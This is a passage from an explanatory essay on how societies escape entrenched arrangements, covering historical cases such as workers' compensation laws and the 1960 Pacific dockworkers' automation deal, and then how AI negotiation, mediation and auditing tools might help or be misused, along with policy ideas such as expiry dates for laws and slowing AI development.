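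Employers and workers could not have made this bargain by private contract, because courts generally refused to enforce a worker's promise, made before an accident, not to sue. An employer who set up an accident fund therefore had to pay workers with weak cases and still face lawsuits from those with strong ones. New Hampshire's first compensation law had the same flaw, because it let workers choose between benefits and a lawsuit after an accident. Only 19 employers joined. The laws that succeeded bound both sides in advance. After a New York court struck down a compulsory law in 1911, most states let employers stay out of the scheme but took away their legal defences against workers' lawsuits if they did.

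Employers and unions that agreed on the principle of workers' compensation still bargained over who would pay for it. In Ohio, employers wanted workers to pay a quarter of the insurance premiums, and the unions wanted them to pay nothing. The governor threatened to veto the unions' bill and helped arrange a compromise in which workers paid 10 per cent (Fishback and Kantor 2000, *The Political Process of Adopting Workers' Compensation*).

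Missouri did not adopt workers' compensation until 1926. Kantor and Fishback (1994), in *Coalition Formation and the Adoption of Workers' Compensation*, describe an alliance between lawyers who earned their living from accident suits and building unions that wanted higher benefits and a state insurance fund. The alliance forced referendums on the laws of 1919 and 1921, and voters rejected both, the first by 52.2 to 47.8 per cent. Some opponents of the 1921 law had voted to add a state insurance fund to it because they expected the fund to put voters off. In 1924 voters rejected the unions' own version by 72.6 to 27.4 per cent. The law they accepted in 1926 had no state fund but paid higher weekly benefits than those in neighbouring Kansas and Illinois.

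The last five states to adopt workers' compensation were all southern, ending with Mississippi in 1948. After accounting for the South's economy and politics, Fishback and Kantor found nothing else about the region that explained the delay. Manufacturing employed 36 per cent of workers in the states that adopted before 1913 but only 16 per cent in those that adopted after 1916. The late states were also much less likely to have strict liability laws, so their employers had less reason to want change.

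The liability laws may not be the only cause, since a state with strong unions would probably pass both kinds of law. Fishback and Kantor allow for union strength, but they had to infer it from each state's mix of industries. Still, their explanation fits the timing well. It suggests that when reformers can't buy out an incumbent, they can make the old arrangement expensive enough that he wants to leave it.

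### The dockworkers' bargain

Dockworkers had more to lose, because containers cut the cost of loading ships mainly by saving labour. When container shipping began in 1956, loading the first ship, the *Ideal-X*, cost 16 cents a tonne, 97 per cent less than the usual method, according to Taipei Times (2024).

The ILWU, the dockworkers' union on the Pacific coast, had protected jobs with detailed work rules. Eight men usually worked in the hold for each hatch, and dockworkers often had to unpack and repack cargo that arrived on pallets. In October 1957 a union committee recommended bargaining over new methods, because refusing might provoke a fight the union would struggle to win. Keesling (1979) adds in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* that lorries and trains were already taking coastal cargo. The employers put $1.5 million into a trial fund in 1959 and tested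 whether the union would keep its word.

The two sides signed the full agreement in October 1960. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the employers could introduce labour-saving machines, cut the number of men in the hold to four and stop hiring people they didn't need. In return they would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, for a total of $29 million including the trial fund. The money guaranteed fully registered dockworkers 35 hours' pay a week if the new methods reduced their work, but not if trade slumped. It also allowed men with 25 years' service to retire at 62.

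The agreement gave each side some protection against the other. The employers' money went into a fund that the union helped run. If dockworkers stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of the annual payment. Arbitrators settled disputes while work continued. The union could still close the whole coast once the contract expired, so the employers had reason to treat the union well.

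The employers gained far more from the agreement than they paid for it. Monaco and Olsson (2005), in *Labor at the Ports*, cite an estimate that productivity gains were worth $120 million, about four times what the agreement cost. Keesling puts the labour savings by the late 1970s at nearly $4.1 billion, but he assumes that ports would have handled the same cargo at the 1960 rate of work. This may overstate the savings, because much of that cargo might not have come if handling it had cost so much.

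As containers spread, the cargo handled per hour rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 1980, while the number of registered dockworkers on the Pacific coast fell from 14,500 to 8,400. The 1966 renewal dropped the wage guarantee but offered $13,000 to men who retired at 62 or later after 25 years' service. The dockworkers who stayed were also lucky. The Vietnam War and a boom in Asian imports kept them employed, according to the Journal of Commerce's *East is West, West is East*.

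Some of the losses fell on people who had little say in the negotiations. Only men who were already fully registered could draw on the 1960 fund, so people who would otherwise have found work on the docks later got nothing from it.

The agreement also left out a question few people could have foreseen. Levinson (2012) explains in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* that containers allowed much of the dockworkers' other work to move to computers or to warehouses miles inland. Disputes over who should pack containers and over guaranteed pay led to a strike that closed the Pacific ports for 134 days in 1971 and 1972. The settlement guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week, according to *Wage Chronology*, a 1974 report by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Both sides are still arguing over automation, but the union has kept much of its strength. Its full-time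 registered members earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the employers' *Contract Highlights*.

Atlantic coast employers also bought dockworkers' consent, but only after a long fight, and they went on paying for decades. The New York branch of the dockworkers' union resolved in 1958 not to handle containers. A strike over automation began in October 1964, and dockworkers rejected a contract that included a guaranteed annual income of $5,800, as Time's *They'd Rather Strike Than Work* reported. The eventual settlement guaranteed established men 1,600 hours' pay a year. Monaco and Olsson write that no new longshoremen entered the trade there between 1964 and 1977. In 2005 a tax on containers was still paying for New York dockworkers' lost hours.

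Job losses are harder to compare. Talley reports in *Port Dockworkers* that American dock jobs fell from 80,000 in 1967 to 11,400 in 1986. But the Pacific coast alone had 8,400 registered dockworkers in 1980, so the two sources probably count different things.

### Going around the incumbents

British employers found another way to escape old dock rules. From 1947 a national scheme gave dockworkers' representatives a share in running the labour force at 84 ports, including all the largest. It left out Felixstowe, which was then a minor port. When containers arrived in the 1960s, Felixstowe could expand without the agreement of the people who controlled work in London.

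El-Sahli and Upward (2017), in *Off the Waterfront*, found that job guarantees protected British dockworkers' employment for as long as they lasted. But the guarantees couldn't keep cargo in the old ports, and much of the trade had moved long before the government abolished them in 1989. Geography also played a part, since containers needed deep water and good road and rail links, which many older ports lacked (*Dockworkers and the introduction of containers in UK shipping*, LSE Business Review, 2017). New competitors can bypass an old arrangement only where its rules leave a gap, so a new port can compete with London, but nobody can set up a rival court system.

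### Giving the vote to those who would gain

Wider voting rights can change who has to consent. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, but southern officials later used literacy tests and other devices to keep most black citizens from the polls. In 1965 the Voting Rights Act suspended the tests and allowed federal officials to register voters. In Mississippi, the share of black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 per cent to about 60 per cent within a few years. The economists Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington found in 2014 that states that had used literacy tests sent more money to counties with larger black populations after the Act.

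The vote also helps with the commitment problem. A politician who promises schools to people who can't vote can break the promise once the protests stop, but if they can vote, they can remove him for it. Southern officials resisted giving up control, however, and Congress had to overrule them after years of campaigning in which protesters risked their lives.

### When a crisis helps

Defeat in the Crimean War pushed Russia's rulers towards reform, and a domestic scandal can have a similar effect. The American senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, but by the middle of 1962 his opponents had badly weakened his bill. That July, newspapers reported how Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. By October, Congress had required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. Congress still left out Kefauver's plan to lower prices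 by making companies license their patents to rivals. The thalidomide scandal had made people afraid of unsafe drugs but had given them no new reason to worry about prices.

A disaster can also help the people in office. The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that after the Elbe flooded in 2002, Germany's main governing party gained about seven percentage points in the affected districts, but kept only about a quarter of that gain at the next election. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded a president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although each dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A government may therefore win more votes by cleaning up after a disaster than by fixing the cause.

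Emergency powers are a greater danger. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline during a state of emergency. Some leaders may have declared an emergency because they already planned to weaken their opponents, so the emergency may not have caused the decline, but it at least made their plans easier to carry out.

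Reform seems most likely to last when people can trace the disaster to a particular rule and someone has already drafted a replacement. Who must act also matters. Congress could tighten drug law over the companies' objections, whereas a president needs only a frightened public and a compliant legislature to extend his own powers in response to a riot.

### How long each route took

| Route | Start | Result | Years |
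|---|---|---|---|
| Buying consent on the Pacific docks | First talks, 1957 | Agreement, 1960 | 3 |
| Drug reform after a scandal | Senate hearings, 1959 | New law, 1962 | 3 |
| Entry by outside ports in Britain | Containers arrive, mid-1960s | End of the old scheme, 1989 | About 25 |
| Making accident lawsuits costly for employers | Liability campaigns, from 1885 | Laws passed in 43 states, 1920 | 35 |
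| Wider voting rights in the American South | Fifteenth Amendment, 1870 | Voting Rights Act, 1965 | 95 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice, and the two shortest times leave out a lot of preparation. By 1960 the Pacific employers and the union had gone twelve years without a coastwide strike, so each had some reason to trust the other. Kefauver had spent more than two years gathering evidence before the thalidomide story broke.

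Losers also have to make a deal while they can still do some damage. The dockworkers' power to strike shrinks as soon as the cranes arrive. If cranes took twenty years to spread along a coast, a union would have time to study them, bargain and test the employers' promises, but if they spread in a year, it might lose most of its power before it knew what to ask for. The ILWU set up its committee on new methods in 1956, and it did not report until October 1957.

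## Whether AI makes escape easier or harder

To escape a poor arrangement, people have to see that a better one exists, commit to it together, compensate or outvote those who would lose, and act while change is still possible. The Pacific dockworkers and their employers did all four. AI affects each step, often making it easier in some ways and harder in others.

### Seeing that something better exists

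People in a bad arrangement may not know how many others would like to leave it. This may have been true of the Somali students, most of whom opposed genital cutting. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research group Forethought, which also publishes MacAskill's essays, describes an AI mediator that could reveal such a majority. The mediator would interview up to 300 people privately, map where they agree, and propose a next step, revising it until most of them could accept it.

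Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) also proposes forecasting tools that would let a councillor ask a question about a proposed rule and get an estimate as good as the best human forecasters'. A related tool would read a draft law or constitution, predict who could abuse it and suggest safer wording. It might have shown the government in the earlier example that its emergency decree made one minister the only legal commander of the police robots.

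But people can also fail to notice that they are doing badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a trial in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees, with no human approving the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets run only for the study, the researchers secretly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one market and the weaker model in another, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. The participants were volunteers from an AI company and the stakes were low, but people who don't know they are losing out under an arrangement are unlikely to campaign to change it.

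### The cost of reaching an agreement

The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were easy. It usually isn't, because people have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. Economists call these burdens *transaction costs*. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents acting for people could reduce them dramatically.

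Suppose a lorry unloads at a warehouse at 5 a.m. and wakes 40 households. Each would pay £10 a year for it to come at 7 instead, which would cost the warehouse £250 a year, so the change would produce a net gain of £150 a year. But each household would have to spend half an hour negotiating, which it values at £6, and the manager's time would cost £60, bringing the cost of reaching a deal to £300. An AI agent might charge each of the 41 parties 50p, which would reduce that cost to £20.50.

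| | People negotiate | Agents negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the change to the households | £400 | £400 |
| Cost to the warehouse | £250 | £250 |
| Cost of reaching agreement | £300 | about £20 |
| Net result | £150 loss | about £130 gain |

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines AI agents making millions of such deals. (He works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) The agent of a family with an asthmatic child would set a high price for diesel lorries to enter their street, and a lorry's agent would pay it or choose another route. The agents would waive the charge for a neighbour in labour who needed to get to hospital.

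By making communication easier, AI could also make some well-known but laborious arrangements practical. Since 1962, economists have had a method for matching two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. It requires everyone to rank many options, which few people have the patience to do. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could produce the ranking from a paragraph about what its user wants.

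But agents don't remove the temptation to lie. A household that claims not to mind the lorry will still get a quiet morning if the others pay. The deal needs 25 households to admit that quiet is worth £10 to them, so it fails if 16 pretend otherwise.

Krier discusses the opposite temptation, in which homeowners hold out for an absurd price before letting a developer build. He proposes that each owner privately tell a shared program the least they would accept, and that the program make the developer a single offer. Since every owner would receive the same price, he says, nobody would gain by exaggerating. But if every owner must agree, the one with the highest minimum can still gain. If three owners would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000, the common price is £30,000. The third owner can raise it to £45,000 by claiming that as their minimum, and a developer with £150,000 to spend will still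 pay. Krier's other safeguard, an annual fee based on the price each owner claims, would do more to discourage this. Forethought concedes that no system can make honesty the best strategy in every negotiation without giving up many good deals.

The best evidence that AI agents can improve group bargaining comes from *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), in which 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In one game an AI adviser suggested offers, in another a coach commented on the player's own offers, and in a third a delegate could trade for the player. Groups gained significantly more in total only when they had access to delegates. Even players who were not using a delegate gained 21.6 per cent when others did, because the delegates proposed better trades. But 44 per cent of participants preferred the adviser and only 19 per cent the delegate. When players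 could change or ignore the AI's suggestions, they did, and lost much of the benefit. The chips had a fixed value, though, and people may have better reasons to overrule an agent that is negotiating about their street.

### Keeping the agreement

The dockworkers at the hypothetical port in the last section refused a good offer because they could not trust the employers to keep to it. Forethought proposes an AI arbitration service for such cases. Both sides would put money into an account that neither controls. If they disagreed, the system would read the contract and the records, question both sides, explain its decision and release the money. Either side could pay for a human review or go to court. The employers' deposit would serve the same purpose as court damages. Lawyers can already arrange this for a port, and cheap arbitration would extend it to bargains too small to justify a lawyer,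 if courts recognised the rulings.

Forethought also describes an AI auditor that can keep secrets. Two rivals would agree on a list of questions, and the AI would read one side's confidential records, ask for anything that seemed missing, and report only its answers and how far it trusted the evidence. The operator would then delete the records. An auditor like this might have eased the 1946 dispute over nuclear inspection, but it would not have settled it, because a government with a hidden reactor would leave it out of the files. Forethought thinks the most useful versions must be very reliable and suggests starting with company accounts.

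Some agreements would fail even if negotiating them took no time or money, because each party gains by breaking them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms whose workers are also customers of their industry. Suppose ten firms each pay a worker 100 for a task that AI can do for 70. Replacing the worker saves a firm 30, but the worker then spends 35 less on the industry's products. The ten firms share that loss equally, so the firm that replaced its worker loses 3.5 and gains 26.5 overall. If all ten firms do the same, each saves 30 but loses 35, leaving it 5 worse off.

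This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back would not last without enforcement. A smaller pact would also fail, because eight firms acting as one would bear 28 of the 35 in losses and still gain by automating. The paper's remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes the other firms, here 31.5. Verified contracts with penalties might also work, but all ten firms would have to sign, and each would prefer to stay out while the other nine held back. The model's basic version may overstate the trap because it assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry. It does show that even when bargaining is easy, someone must be able to make every firm take part.

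### Paying or outvoting the losers

AI agents could help large groups whose members each have little at stake, such as the railway passengers whom the canal company's inquiry kept waiting. Krier expects the agents of ten thousand such people to form a coalition almost instantly and bargain or campaign together.

But a bargain depends on the rights and money each side starts with. If the warehouse has the right to unload at 5 a.m., the households must pay it at least £250 to move the delivery to 7, whereas if the households have the right to quiet, the warehouse must move it at its own expense. If the warehouse had the right on a poorer street, where each household could afford only £5, the residents would offer £200 in total and the lorry would keep coming at 5, although they would lose just as much sleep. Krier acknowledges that the starting rights are a political choice. He suggests public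 vouchers for agents, and equal votes instead of money for some community decisions. Vouchers would give the poorer street a competent negotiator but no more money to offer, so the equal votes matter more.

People may also get less simply because an AI represents them. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) ran a game in which at least two of three players had to agree on how to split 12 points. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", though people made every decision. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned £0.73 a round and those labelled human earned £0.88. Most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and about 30 per cent came from being left out of deals. Telling players that the AI was acting for a person made no clear difference. The prejudice didn't noticeably fade over ten rounds, though it may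 as agents become familiar.

Krier admits that none of these tools can bind a ruler. He hopes automated audits would make broken promises and bribes easier to see. That helps while citizens can still vote the government out, but it would not have helped the partly entrenched ruler described earlier, who needed a pension his successor could not cancel.

### The same tools in other hands

A coup also has a switching threshold. An officer who joins alone goes to prison, and he can't safely ask his colleagues whether they would join. A confidential service that revealed pledges only once enough officers had signed would help plotters just as it would have helped Chinese parents who wanted to stop binding their daughters' feet. Cartels often break down because members secretly undercut one another, and an auditor that could check each firm's sales without revealing them to the others would remove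 the suspicion of cheating. Forethought itself lists price-fixing, crime rings and coups among the likely abuses.

Incumbents can also turn agents to their advantage. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring to a platform from those the platform provides. A shopping site's own agent may steer customers towards the products that earn it most, and the site can block outside agents. Easier communication can also overwhelm the institutions that have to respond to it. Employers already complain of receiving too many AI-written job applications. If a planning office must answer every objection, a company that profits from delay could have its agents write a hundred thousand.

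*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that AI decision-making tools should do more good than harm overall, because few people are malicious and most bad decisions come from misunderstanding or poor coordination. This argument is reasonable for everyday disputes but weaker for permanent lock-in, which a single malicious group could cause. The guide acknowledges this danger and supports making the tools widely available so that no single group gets far ahead. Forethought would favour tools that are hardest to abuse, such as open mediation, over secret ones.

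### Whether the tools arrive in time

Forethought expects businesses to adopt these tools first and governments, diplomats and the public later, because there is little profit in improving treaties. Some institutions will also resist. A ministry has little reason to open its files to an AI auditor that will check them against its public statements. If AI negotiation takes a lot of computing power, rich users will benefit most for some years.

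Britain's research agency ARIA is trying to speed up the development of AI agents that can negotiate and check on one another securely. Its *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million for this work. In the document setting out the programme's reasoning, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is already "collapsing" the costs of coordination. The programme's centrepiece is a small physical economy in which agents run businesses while rival teams earn rewards for finding ways to cheat them. ARIA planned to launch this test site in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

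*‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, a post on an online forum, is more hopeful. Its author thinks today's models are probably good enough for the tools that everyone needs. Treaties and the oversight of AI companies may require better models, but only a few people would have to use them. The author accepts that the plan fails if AI progress is very fast. One commenter points out that in 1980 the internet would have sounded like an even greater aid to sensible decisions, but it turned out to do both good and harm. Another worries about a few well-coordinated factions, each wrong about something important and hostile to the rest. The author agrees that current models will probably have mixed effects too, but thinks the heads of AI companies are more worried about causing a disaster than the heads of social media companies were.

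### Keeping a way out

If the tools may come late, governments can still try to keep today's arrangements open to change. With an expiry date, for example, an emergency power lapses if parliament is too deadlocked to act, instead of staying in force. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions end after a period such as 20 years unless legislators renew them. Since 20 years could be far too long during an intelligence explosion, it suggests that the period might be measured in computation instead of time.

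A government can often renew powers that are due to expire if it wants to keep them. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress put an expiry date on 16 new surveillance powers. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, though the other two lapsed in 2020. Expiry dates are less suited to laws that protect the public than to powers over it, because a company that dislikes a safety law can then get rid of it just by blocking its renewal.

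Countries can also sign treaties that are openly temporary. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to set up Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Talks on a permanent version began in 1969, and it came into force in 1973. *How to Make the Future Better* credits the interim terms with helping to persuade the other countries to join. It recommends the same approach for questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as who may use resources in space.

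The danger is that one member may use the interim period to get so far ahead that it no longer needs the others. Intelsat had a mild form of this problem: Comsat, the American company that first managed the network, kept the job for 15 years, about six years longer than the interim agreements lasted. With AI, one member could gain a much bigger lead in a few years.

Spreading computing power among several countries would make such a lead less likely. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already control essential steps in making advanced chips. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that democratic allies of the United States build more data centres and chip factories, so that they keep some bargaining power after an intelligence explosion begins. Within a country, an army could buy its AI systems from several companies, so that no one supplier could turn them all against the government.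 But spreading computing power also makes it harder to agree to slow down. Two holders may be able to reach an agreement, but among ten, as with the ten firms above, each has more reason to leave the sacrifice to the others.

Governments can also prepare legal powers and staff before they need them. Parliament in 1833 had too few factory inspectors, and the US Commerce Department in June 2026 had no law that fitted advanced AI models. If passing a law takes five years and building a competent agency takes two, a government that has done both in advance can respond in weeks instead of seven years. The law could take effect only once a stated condition is met. *How to Make the Future Better* gives the example of limits on claiming resources in space that would begin only when the space economy reached 1 per cent of the Earth's. Companies may accept such a rule more easily before it restricts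 them.

However, a less careful government could later misuse the same power. An agency that can shut down any AI model within a day could shut down the ones the opposition uses. The law can reduce this risk by, for example, letting the agency suspend a model for a month and requiring a court to approve anything longer, but that works only while the courts are independent.

Slowing AI development would give every other measure more time to work. Governments could require safety tests for AI systems that do AI research, or agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year. A country well ahead of its rivals could also slow down without losing its lead. *How to Make the Future Better* argues that American and Chinese leaders would both dislike an economy that doubled every six months, since they too might lose power.

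Whether two countries could trust each other to go slowly depends on how soon each would catch the other cheating. Suppose each gets 10 a month while both go slowly and 4 a month if both race. A country that secretly speeds up gets 30 a month until its rival notices, and then both race. Over two years, if the rival took three months to notice, the cheater would gain 60 and then lose 126 compared with keeping the agreement, so it would do better to keep it. If the rival took six months, the cheater would gain 120 and lose only 108.

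This assumes the rival can still respond. If a few months of secret progress gave the cheater a permanent lead, the rival could not punish it afterwards. Better software is much easier to hide than a power station, so limits on research look less enforceable than limits on chips and electricity. But limits on chips and electricity would do less to slow an intelligence explosion driven mainly by software.

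A slowdown also needs the consent of governments or companies, but 80,000 Hours points out that anyone can start building a useful tool without it. The two efforts conflict only where the tools need better models. Work on tools for mediation and simple negotiation can begin with existing models, so it could continue during a pause in training new ones.
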